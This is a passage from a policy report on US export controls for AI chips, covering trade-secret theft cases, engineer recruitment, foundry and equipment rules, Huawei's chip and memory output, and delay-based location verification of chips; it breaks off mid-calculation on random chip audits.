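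The deemed export rule wouldn't have stopped Google from showing Ding these files, because he had been a permanent resident since 2021. The 2022 rule on US persons covered him, but he wasn't doing the work it restricts, such as supplying or servicing a chip factory. Prosecutors could convict him because he copied documents. If he had left with only his general experience of running large clusters, they would have had little to charge him with.

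A second engineer, Chenguang Gong (not the Fanyue Gong of the Gatekeeper case), got a much longer sentence of nearly four years. He had stolen trade secrets from an American defense company, including designs for sensors that detect missile launches. According to the US Department of Justice, he had also sought money from Chinese talent programs to develop signal-processing chips and told them the chips had military uses. The deemed export rule did not apply to him either, because he had been a US citizen since 2011.

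American courts often can't reach the companies abroad that benefit from such thefts. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, 2026). The US government had first imposed sanctions for trade-secret theft that February, under a 2022 law, on a Russian broker and two companies (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026). Sanctions can make it harder for a company to do business abroad, but the company keeps whatever its engineers have learned.

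### Recruitment by Chinese companies

Some of the most valuable recruits for Chinese chipmakers have never worked in the United States. Chips are hard to manufacture partly because a process can have hundreds of steps, and engineers learn how to adjust them through years of failures. Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research executive who later worked at Samsung, became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. SMIC began mass-producing 14-nanometer chips two years later. Liang wasn't the only reason, but he had already solved many of the same problems elsewhere.

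Other recruitment may have been illegal. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of unlawfully poaching engineers. They accused SMIC of using a company registered in Samoa as a cover for hiring in Taiwan. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese competitor. They alleged that one engineer had copied out about 600 manufacturing steps by hand before leaving, which software that monitors large downloads would not have detected.

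A Reuters investigation that month described Chinese recruitment of former engineers from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Recruits received signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000, and some worked under false names. These engineers are bound mainly by Dutch law and their old contracts. The EAR would apply if they brought controlled American technology, or if they were US persons doing restricted work.

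Chinese AI companies also hire openly. Wu Yonghui left Google in early 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance, and in December 2025 Tencent named Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, as its chief AI scientist. Recruits don't have to move to China. The Financial Times reported in November 2024 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan were building AI teams in California. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so American companies there can do little to keep their staff, though they can protect their documents.

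### Where AI researchers work

Nobody publishes a reliable count of engineers who move from American to Chinese chip companies. The figures for AI researchers are better. MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank, studied authors of papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019 and 2022. It published the second study in 2024. Its "top-tier" group is roughly the best fifth of the field:

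| Top-tier AI researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |

These shares put a lower limit on how many Chinese-educated researchers were abroad. Even if everyone working in China in 2022 had studied there, 19 of the 47 percentage points must have been elsewhere:

(47 − 28) ÷ 47 ≈ 40 percent

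The same calculation for 2019 gives 62 percent. China was therefore keeping or bringing back a larger share of its researchers, but it was also training many more of them. The data come from a single conference and predate the American immigration measures of 2025.

Most leading Chinese AI researchers who settle in the United States stay. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace followed up on 100 who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions.

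DeepSeek has relied much less on American training. In April 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers named on its papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some American experience. Tighter rules on foreign staff in the United States could not have affected most of this team, though people who had worked in America may have passed on useful methods.

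### Screening and immigration

At a House China committee hearing in April 2026, witness Yusuf Mahmood warned that the United States was "not prepared to secure our AI systems" and described a broad Chinese campaign of theft. Representative André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, said immigration restrictions and funding cuts could do more to help China win, according to the news agency IANS.

The case for screening is that one trusted employee can copy work that cost billions of dollars, and a prosecution comes too late to recover it. Ding's case supports closer monitoring of what employees copy more than it supports screening by nationality or visa, since Ding had a green card and Gong was a citizen. Senior executives are also a risk, which background checks on students and new graduates would not address. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang,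 formerly of Megaspeed, raised the question of whether Nvidia's chip designs could have been exposed, which he denies, and what safeguards the company had.

The government has already tried a broad campaign, the China Initiative, which the Justice Department began in 2018 and the Biden administration ended in 2022. The Wire China says its prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin mostly failed. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in *PNAS* in 2023, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research and 61 percent had thought about leaving. Far fewer left, but a university can lose a scientist's work even if the scientist stays, for example if they stop applying for federal grants.

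Carson's argument rests on how much American AI depends on immigrants. When Meta announced its superintelligence lab in 2025, seven of the 11 researchers it introduced were born in China, according to The New York Times. That year the Trump administration imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B visas, the main visas for skilled workers, and proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut. Chinese authorities also worry about losing people. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that they had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States.

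Carson has the stronger case against broad immigration limits. If most leading Chinese researchers stay in the United States for years, keeping them out would deprive American laboratories of far more people than it would stop from taking know-how back to China. Some of those turned away would work for Chinese companies instead. His argument is weaker against narrow checks, such as limiting who can open a laboratory's most sensitive files, because these affect few people and apply equally to citizens.

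BIS could also require deemed export licenses for the AI chip technology it now excludes. If 5,000 engineers needed one, applications would rise by about a sixth from the 30,500 that BIS processed in 2025, and each engineer would wait two months at the current average. Under its present policy, BIS would approve most of the applications, and the engineers would learn the same things as before. If it refused most of them, American companies would lose the engineers, and their Chinese competitors could hire them.

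## Can China make its own AI chips with foreign equipment and factories?

A Chinese chip designer that can't buy Nvidia's chips can have its own made in China on imported equipment, or order them from a foreign foundry if it hides what they are for. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. About a third will contain foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. SMIC, the foundry Huawei relies on most, still needs American, Dutch and Japanese machines.

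### What goes into an AI chip

A designer plans the chip, usually with American software. A foundry then builds it up in layers on a silicon wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine projects a pattern of light, and other machines add material, etch it away and check for faults. The foundry cuts the wafer into dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. Finally, a packaging company mounts one or more of these dies next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of ordinary memory dies. Thousands of tiny wires connect the memory to the processor dies, so that they don't have to wait for data.

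China has capable chip designers but depends on foreign suppliers for much of the rest:

| Input | What China still buys abroad | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Design | American design software | US licenses for some tools |
| Lithography | Dutch and Japanese machines | Dutch block on the most advanced type; Dutch and Japanese licenses for some others |
| Other machines | Etching, deposition and inspection tools | US licenses, often only for certain factories |
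| Foundry work | Advanced dies from Taiwan | US licenses and checks on the designer |
| HBM | South Korean and American memory | US licenses since December 2024 |
| Packaging | Advanced packaging from Taiwan | US checks on the finished chip |

The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The Dutch government has kept them out of China since 2019, at American urging. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines instead and exposes the same layer several times to get finer patterns, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

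Defects matter more on large dies. Suppose a factory leaves 0.2 fatal defects per square centimeter, scattered at random. The share of dies with no defect, called the yield, is then:

665 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 6.65) ≈ 26 percent

400 mm² die: e^(−0.2 × 4.00) ≈ 45 percent

Those are roughly the die sizes in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best AI chip of 2025, and in the Ascend 950 that followed. A standard wafer has room for about 80 of the large dies or 143 of the small ones. At the illustrative defect rate used here, about 21 of the large dies or 64 of the small ones would work. Epoch thinks yield is the likely reason Huawei switched to smaller dies. The 950 does about half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

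### The Huawei dies that TSMC made

In October 2024, TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart, found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend 910B. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to a report by the House Select Committee on China, TSMC had made nearly three million of these dies for Sophgo, a Chinese designer that ordered them as its own product and diverted them to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put it on the Entity List in January 2025.

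The 910C uses two dies, so three million dies would be enough for up to 1.5 million chips. Each chip does about 80 percent of an H100's arithmetic, which makes the total about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is nearly twice Epoch's central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China through 2025, so one false customer at a foundry may have supplied more computing power than all known smugglers combined. Huawei still needed memory and packaging to finish the chips, so it didn't get this computing power at once.

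In an August letter to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million. That is about $170 per die. The committee also wrote that TSMC faced a potential penalty of $1 billion, which is about the legal maximum of twice the wafers' value.

### Which designers a foundry can trust

A foundry can't easily tell how powerful a customer's chip will be. Its contract may forbid it to study the design, and performance is hard to work out from a design file. In 2023 BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits, and that a customer could order small dies and pay another company to combine them.

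The foundry rule of January 2025 therefore relies on things companies can check. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometer process, or a newer one, is a restricted AI chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security allowed three ways to overcome this presumption:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple and Boeing.
- The designer is "authorized". To qualify, it must be based in Taiwan or a closely allied country, have no Chinese parent, and answer questions about itself that the foundry passes on to BIS every quarter.
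- The foundry, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, attests that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Chips without HBM get a higher limit in later years.

The 30-billion limit left a gap. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832. A chip that performed equally well per transistor but stayed just below the limit would score:

15,832 × 30 ÷ 80 ≈ 5,900

That is above 4,800, the threshold at which any data center chip needs a license. Sending such a chip to China without one would still be illegal, but the foundry would no longer have to presume that the chip was restricted and would again rely on the customer's word.

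### Doubts about the foundry rule in 2026

The foundry rule set out which chips companies had to treat as restricted, but the worldwide license requirement for those chips came from the AI Diffusion Rule. A correction in the Federal Register (2025) confirmed that requirement in February 2025. Three months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, so lawyers could reasonably ask whether a foundry still needed a license to send dies to an unvetted designer in a country like Singapore.

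In a July 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Elizabeth Warren argued that BIS had "inadvertently stripped" the foundry rule of the license requirement that made it work. She also noted that BIS had posted guidance in June under a filename that referred to the foundry rule, then renamed the file. The guidance didn't mention the problem. The Miami Herald reported that Senators Jim Banks and Andy Kim had written to Kessler that month about overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies ordering custom chips.

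The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) seems to have regarded the rule as still in force. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026), issued in April, gave designers until December 31 to apply for approved status. Authorized designers that apply in time keep their status for 180 days, while those that miss the deadline lose it. The House committee also believed that TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule. There is no public evidence that another company like Sophgo took advantage of the uncertainty, though BIS has not said whether it looked for one.

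### How the November 2026 rule narrows the list

In August the House committee suggested that BIS formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and write a separate license requirement for foundries. BIS did both in November. A foundry or packaging company now needs a license to send a restricted advanced chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorized.

BIS also closed the transistor-count route to many designers, the National Law Review explains. Designers can no longer use it if they or their ultimate parents are in China, other countries of concern, or the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, such as Malaysia and Singapore. These designers generally have to be approved or authorized. A Chinese-headquartered company can be neither, so a foundry would now need a license to fill an order like Sophgo's. The presumption also covers chips that aren't meant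 for AI, so Chinese designers of phone and car processors could lose access to TSMC's advanced processes too.

Holland & Knight points out that Israeli companies can't become authorized because Israel is outside the favored country groups, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A dishonest buyer, meanwhile, could set up a design company in Taiwan or Germany and hide its Chinese owner. BIS could catch this through the ownership questions and quarterly reports, but only if its analysts check the answers.

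### Machines for factories that aren't on a list

Chinese companies spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the main foreign toolmakers, including Applied Materials, ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to the House committee. Most of these purchases were legal. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024.

In December 2024 BIS extended its controls to many foreign-made tools, dividing them into two groups, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. A short list of critical tools needs a license for any destination in China. Almost all the other controlled tools need one only if they are for a company marked "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. BIS initially marked 16 companies this way, according to Mondaq's *New Rules Further Restrict China's Access To Semiconductor Technology*. The rules can apply to a foreign-made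 tool that contains a single American chip, and BIS tells sellers to presume that every tool contains one.

But BIS exempted tools shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and some other allied countries, which have their own controls. Since 2023 the Netherlands has required licenses for ASML's better immersion DUV machines, which sharpen the image by shining light through water, and it added two older models in 2024. Japan has required licenses for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Neither country's controls fully match the American ones. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell China lithography machines and service its factories in ways that American companies could not (Pottinger (2026), in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*).

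ASML plans to begin shipping certain advanced lithography systems to China by the end of 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Urges U.S. Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026). In his letter, Moolenaar (2026) asked for an American rule that would stop such shipments to advanced factories whether or not the Dutch act. The United States could probably do this, since it claims jurisdiction over machines with American parts, but it would be overruling an ally whose cooperation made the EUV ban possible. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would require the administration to try diplomacy first.

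American companies need a license to sell a Chinese factory tools that they know will be used to make advanced chips, whether or not the factory is on the Entity List. That use is hard to know in advance when a factory makes older chips today but may upgrade next year. Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7-nanometer line at a Shanghai factory that was not on the list. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, Commerce had sent letters to some American toolmakers by April 2026 restricting sales to Hua Hong, although the group was under no trade sanctions (FDD (2026)). The letters would not stop the new line if Huali had already bought the tools it needed or could buy them from a Japanese supplier.

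### Spare parts and repairs

A chipmaking machine needs parts, software updates and repairs for as long as it runs, so the government of the country that supplied it keeps some control after the sale. But the 2022 US limits on Americans who service advanced Chinese chip factories generally don't apply to Dutch and Japanese engineers.

In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories were also upgrading older ASML machines without ASML's help, using second-hand components and hiring outside engineers to install them. The upgrades helped them keep making 7-nanometer chips without buying newly restricted machines. BIS can't easily find out where such parts went. Its officers need China's permission to visit a factory and may wait months for it, and Chinese security personnel escort them on the visit.

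American law is strict about supplies to companies on the Entity List. In April 2026 Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, agreed to pay more than $1.5 million for selling polyvinyl alcohol brushes that factories can use in chipmaking to SMIC, which is on the list, Kharon reports. A senior executive told BIS that the company hadn't known it needed a license. Yet a foreign company can lawfully sell a machine worth millions to a nearby factory that isn't on the list.

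### How many AI chips China makes

In January 2026 Congress heard an estimate that China produced 1 to 3 percent as much AI computing power as the United States and its allies. Other estimates cover only Huawei. The Council on Foreign Relations compared Huawei with Nvidia, using production figures that the Council called very aggressive. The Institute for Progress compared Huawei's output with all American output, and David Feith cited its figures in testimony in June 2026.

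| Estimate for 2026 | Huawei's output | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress | 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents | 1 to 2 percent of US output |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents | Under 4 percent of Nvidia's output |
| Council on Foreign Relations | 2 million chips | 4 percent of Nvidia's output |

The Institute for Progress and Epoch disagree mainly about Huawei. A B300 counts as about 3.4 H100s, so the institute's range converts to 210,000 to 550,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch's 880,000. The institute's figure for the whole United States converts to about 23.5 million, close to Epoch's 23 million for Nvidia alone.

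The estimate of 1 to 3 percent is roughly compatible with Epoch's. If Google, Amazon and other designers together produce half as much as Nvidia, including them lowers Huawei's share from 3.8 to about 2.6 percent. China's share is higher than Huawei's because other Chinese companies also design AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips, apparently in 2025, when Huawei made about 800,000 by Epoch's count. China's share in 2026 is probably between 1 and 5 percent.

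Outsiders have underestimated Huawei's chip output before. American officials thought the company could make no more than about 200,000 chips in 2025. The council deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, double the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch now uses that figure as its central estimate for the year. But Nvidia's output grew so fast that Huawei's share stayed small.

According to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), White House officials reportedly considered a much higher forecast of "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026 when they decided to allow H200 sales to China. Three million 910Cs would equal about 2.4 million H100s, or roughly a tenth of Nvidia's output. To make that many, Huawei would have needed far more memory than it seems to have.

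### Memory as the limit

SMIC can probably print enough dies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated its advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, of which Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. Even if only 10 percent of the dies worked, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 1.7 million Ascend 950s a year:

20,000 × 12 × 143 × 0.10 ÷ 2 ≈ 1.7 million

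HBM is much scarcer. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the American controls of December 2024, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's production in 2026 shows how much depends on it:

| Chips | Memory | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
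| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Huawei's 1.07 million 950-type chips provide about 540,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and its 910Cs provide the remaining 340,000. The 910Cs and the 80,000 950DTs with smuggled memory contain foreign HBM, and together they account for more than 40 percent of Huawei's computing power that year. Slower memory can only partly replace foreign HBM, because the 950PR, which uses it, has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. The 950PR is better suited to reading a prompt than to writing the reply.

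Even the figure for Chinese HBM may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei says it uses its own HBM designs but hasn't said who makes them. Chinese companies still get South Korean and American HBM on the gray market, according to a Reuters report cited in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). An HBM stack is about a centimeter across, so it is far easier to hide than a server.

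According to the same report, prices of Chinese AI chips rose 20 to 50 percent within two months. Huawei now lists the 950DT at more than 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000. Epoch had assumed a price of about $20,000, and at that price Nvidia's B300 offered 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 offers more than six times as much if it still costs about $40,000. Huawei admitted in September that it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026).

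Epoch estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, it would make about one million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, around 1 percent of Nvidia's output. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, so by then the weakness of Huawei's processors would matter nearly as much as the shortage of memory. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. That would be a small share of the world's computing power, but more than enough to train a leading model by today's standards.

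### Whether equipment controls last longer than chip controls

Equipment is easier to control than chips. A handful of companies make the most important machines, which are large, need expert installation and depend on a supply of parts. Unlike a chip, a lithography machine can't be used over the internet. The closest equivalent is ordering chips from a foreign foundry, which can at least inspect what it is making.

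The best evidence is the ban on EUV machines, which has applied to all of China since 2019. The House committee says China still can't make 5-nanometer chips at scale, and Epoch doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines to matter until after 2030. By contrast, the controls on chips needed major revisions in 2023, 2025 and 2026 because buyers kept finding legal ways around them.

The controls on DUV machines have been much less effective, because they often depended on who the buyer was. Chinese factories used the delay to buy machines that will work for many years, and new export controls can't undo those purchases. Restrictions on parts and service could still reduce the machines' output, but only if the Dutch and Japanese governments join in. The effect would also shrink each year as Chinese engineers learn to do the repairs.

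Equipment controls are more durable when they cover all of China and the governments of all the main suppliers agree to them. They also work slowly, because a machine withheld today would have taken months to install and more months to produce good chips. A government that wants to limit China's computing power in 2027 therefore has to rely mainly on controls on chips and HBM.

### Do the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

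Nvidia and other opponents of the controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry faster than it otherwise would. Chinese state media agree. In the Global Times article *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, Zhang (2026) wrote that tighter American controls were accelerating China's drive for self-sufficiency, and reported that CXMT's revenue had risen more than sevenfold in a year. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Jensen Huang says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

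The controls clearly helped Huawei find customers. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance would have bought more from Nvidia if they could have, and their engineers are now helping to improve Huawei's software, which is still well behind Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia when the training runs failed, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. With no Nvidia chips available, it would have had to keep trying.

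Revenue is a poor measure of self-sufficiency, though. CXMT credited part of its growth to higher memory prices during a worldwide shortage, and its revenue figure covers all its memory, most of which isn't HBM. When Huawei can't get enough HBM, extra demand raises its prices more than its output. The higher profits can pay for new factories, but the controls restrict many of the machines those factories need.

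Beijing was also committed to self-sufficiency long before the chip controls. It announced its Made in China 2025 plan in 2015. According to Pottinger, its semiconductor subsidies since 2014 total an estimated $145 billion, and it set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025, the month Washington agreed to allow H200 sales. Jon Finer, who held Pottinger's former White House post under President Biden, told the same hearing that he knew of no evidence that China would slow its efforts if it could buy better American chips (Finer (2026), in *Written Statement of Jon Finer*). Wei Shaojun of the China Semiconductor Industry Association has said the purpose of importing is "to catch up better".

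The controls have probably made Chinese companies try harder to make their own AI chips, but have also made it more difficult for them to succeed. Selling China more AI chips would take some customers from Huawei but probably wouldn't change Beijing's plans, and selling it more chipmaking machines and HBM would help Huawei directly. The critics' argument would be much stronger if CXMT began making HBM in volume on Chinese machines. The chip controls would then still protect Huawei from foreign competition in China, but the equipment controls would no longer limit how much Huawei could sell there.

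## Could chips be tracked after they are sold?

An AI chip needs much less support from its maker than a chipmaking machine, so Nvidia and BIS may not know where a chip is a year after it is sold. Licenses and shipping records show where the chip was supposed to go. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

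Location verification would use the chip itself to check its location while it runs. GPS is unreliable for this because its signals are often too weak inside a data center, and researchers have faked them with about $200 of equipment. Internet addresses are also poor evidence. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips behind addresses that appeared to be in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), but Lava warned that the chips could be elsewhere and their traffic routed through China.

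### Measuring distance by delay

The most promising method, described in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), would rely on the speed of light. The chip holds a secret key. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, which the chip signs with the key and returns. The signature shows which chip replied, and the owner can't prepare the reply in advance because the challenge is new each time.

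The landmark also times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, and they have to make the trip twice, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × (round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2)

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. With a landmark in Singapore, such a reply rules out mainland China. Even the southern tip of Hainan is about 2,000 km away, so a reply from there over fiber would take at least 20 milliseconds. Putting a computer in Singapore to receive the challenge would not help a smuggler, because the computer would have to forward the challenge to the chip in China and wait for the signature, which takes just as long.

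The formula gives only an upper limit on the chip's distance. A slow reply can come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection, and every extra millisecond, including the time the chip needs to sign, adds 100 km to the limit. Internet traffic also takes detours. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York traveled about 11,050 km, although the cities are 7,500 km apart.

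An undated implementation outline with the same title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommends taking a series of measurements, typically 20, and using the fastest. Several landmarks can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. The outline cites research that located internet-connected machines to within about 100 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best achievable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

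That is good enough for Malaysia but not for northern Vietnam. Hanoi is about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within 1.4 milliseconds. Ordinary network delays would cause many legitimate data centers to fail that test. The outline suggests placing more landmarks near such borders, or adding GPS with authenticated signals, which would require owners to install antennas.

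### Why a failed check isn't proof

Regulators would have to choose between a strict test and a forgiving one. The strict test assumes that signals travel at 300 km per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum. No signal can travel faster, but a 10-millisecond reply then shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km, so honest owners need faster connections to show that their chips are not in a forbidden country. After trying this with real network data, IAPS thought the test might fail to clear honest owners' chips more than half the time.

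The forgiving version measures how long messages normally take between known places and uses those times to narrow down where the chip could be. A smuggler can beat it by leasing a private fiber line, which is faster than the public internet and makes the chip seem closer than it is. IAPS estimated that a line from Kaliningrad in Russia to Gdansk in Poland, about 80 miles, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Someone hiding a thousand chips worth $30,000 each could easily afford that.

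A smuggler can also delay replies on purpose. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays shifted a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 percent chance of going unnoticed. The Heritage Foundation, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, replies that added delay widens the area where the chip could be, which would look suspicious. That works if regulators set a time limit and treat slower chips as unverified, but they still wouldn't know which of the slow chips are in China.

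The simplest way to evade tracking is never to connect the chip to a landmark. To notice that a chip was missing, regulators would need a registry of chips and their owners, and a deadline for each chip's first reply. Broken chips would also stop replying, but chips seldom break. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. If 2,000 stopped replying, breakdowns would be unlikely to be the reason.

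An invented example shows what regulators could do with such imperfect results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 data centers have diverted chips, and the check flags 90 percent of the guilty ones and 5 percent of the honest ones:

guilty sites flagged: 20 × 0.90 = 18

honest sites flagged: 980 × 0.05 = 49

Nearly three-quarters of the flagged sites would be innocent, so a flag alone couldn't justify a penalty. But BIS could find 18 of the 20 guilty sites by visiting 67 places instead of 1,000. That would be a large improvement for an agency with more leads than it can follow. The outline recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over hours or days, which should reduce wasted visits.

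Even a perfect location check wouldn't show who is using the chip. A server in Johor would give the same reply whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, so the check does nothing to enforce the limits on renting chips to Chinese companies.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia privately demonstrated its own location feature in late 2025. An Nvidia official said the feature would estimate a chip's position from how long the chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Nvidia now offers location checks through Fleet Intelligence, its free software for managing large numbers of AI chips.

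Nvidia describes the product mainly as a way to find overheating, faulty or idle chips. The customer installs a small program on each server, and the program sends data on power, temperature, errors and use to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The customer sees the results on a dashboard. The program can't change the server's settings, and its source code is public.

Fleet Intelligence also performs attestation, in which the chip sends signed evidence that it is genuine and that its built-in software is unaltered. The check runs daily or on demand. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. This excludes the H100 and H200, Hopper chips that appear in several of the main smuggling cases. The hardware may not be the reason for this limit. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control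 battleground* reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based verification on an H100, using rented Google servers as landmarks.

It is less clear who learns a chip's location. Jacobs wrote in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia can see if its chips appear in forbidden regions. But Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* that the company doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer. Nvidia says customers can use the software to verify location for BIS audits, but it hasn't said whether BIS will get the data at other times.

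At first the software was voluntary, so a smuggler could decline it. By November 2026 cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would start, which chips it covers or what happens to a company that refuses.

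Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 chips, which is fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone had imported by November 2025. That count also doesn't measure accuracy, and the published accuracy figures come mostly from experiments on ordinary internet-connected machines whose owners weren't trying to hide them.

Requiring the software only of neoclouds leaves a larger gap, because a smuggler's front company could say that it will use the servers itself and so isn't a neocloud. Nvidia would do better to require any unfamiliar foreign buyer with a large order to use the software.

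### Audits, visits and recalled chips

An inventory audit compares the chips a buyer has with the chips it received. The auditor needs a complete list of serial numbers, which BIS often lacks. BIS records show total shipments but not what is at a site today. According to Avellar and Grunewald, BIS requires regular inventory reports only from certain preapproved data centers. It could extend that requirement to other buyers.

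Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed shows how an incomplete count can mislead. Jensen Huang said in November 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, although its first count had missed about 50,000. Counts also go out of date. Tom's Hardware reports that in April 2026 Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract for 68.4 megawatts of data center capacity. Any servers there had to move or change hands, and a count from the previous November couldn't show where they went.

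On-site inspectors can open servers, switch them on and question staff, which would have exposed the replicas in the Super Micro case. A remote check would have exposed them too, without anyone traveling to Asia, because a replica that doesn't work can't sign a challenge. Inspectors also tend to visit the places a company declares. Avellar and Grunewald compare this with nuclear inspections in Iraq in the 1980s, which concentrated on known facilities and missed a secret weapons program.

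Video inspections save auditors a trip, but a company can stage the scene or replace the feed with an AI-generated one. Auditors can make this deception harder by asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send randomly chosen chips to a US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. The arithmetic favors the inspector. If an owner has diverted 10 percent of its chips, the chance that 30 random requests all miss the diverted ones is:

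0.9^30 ≈ 4 percent

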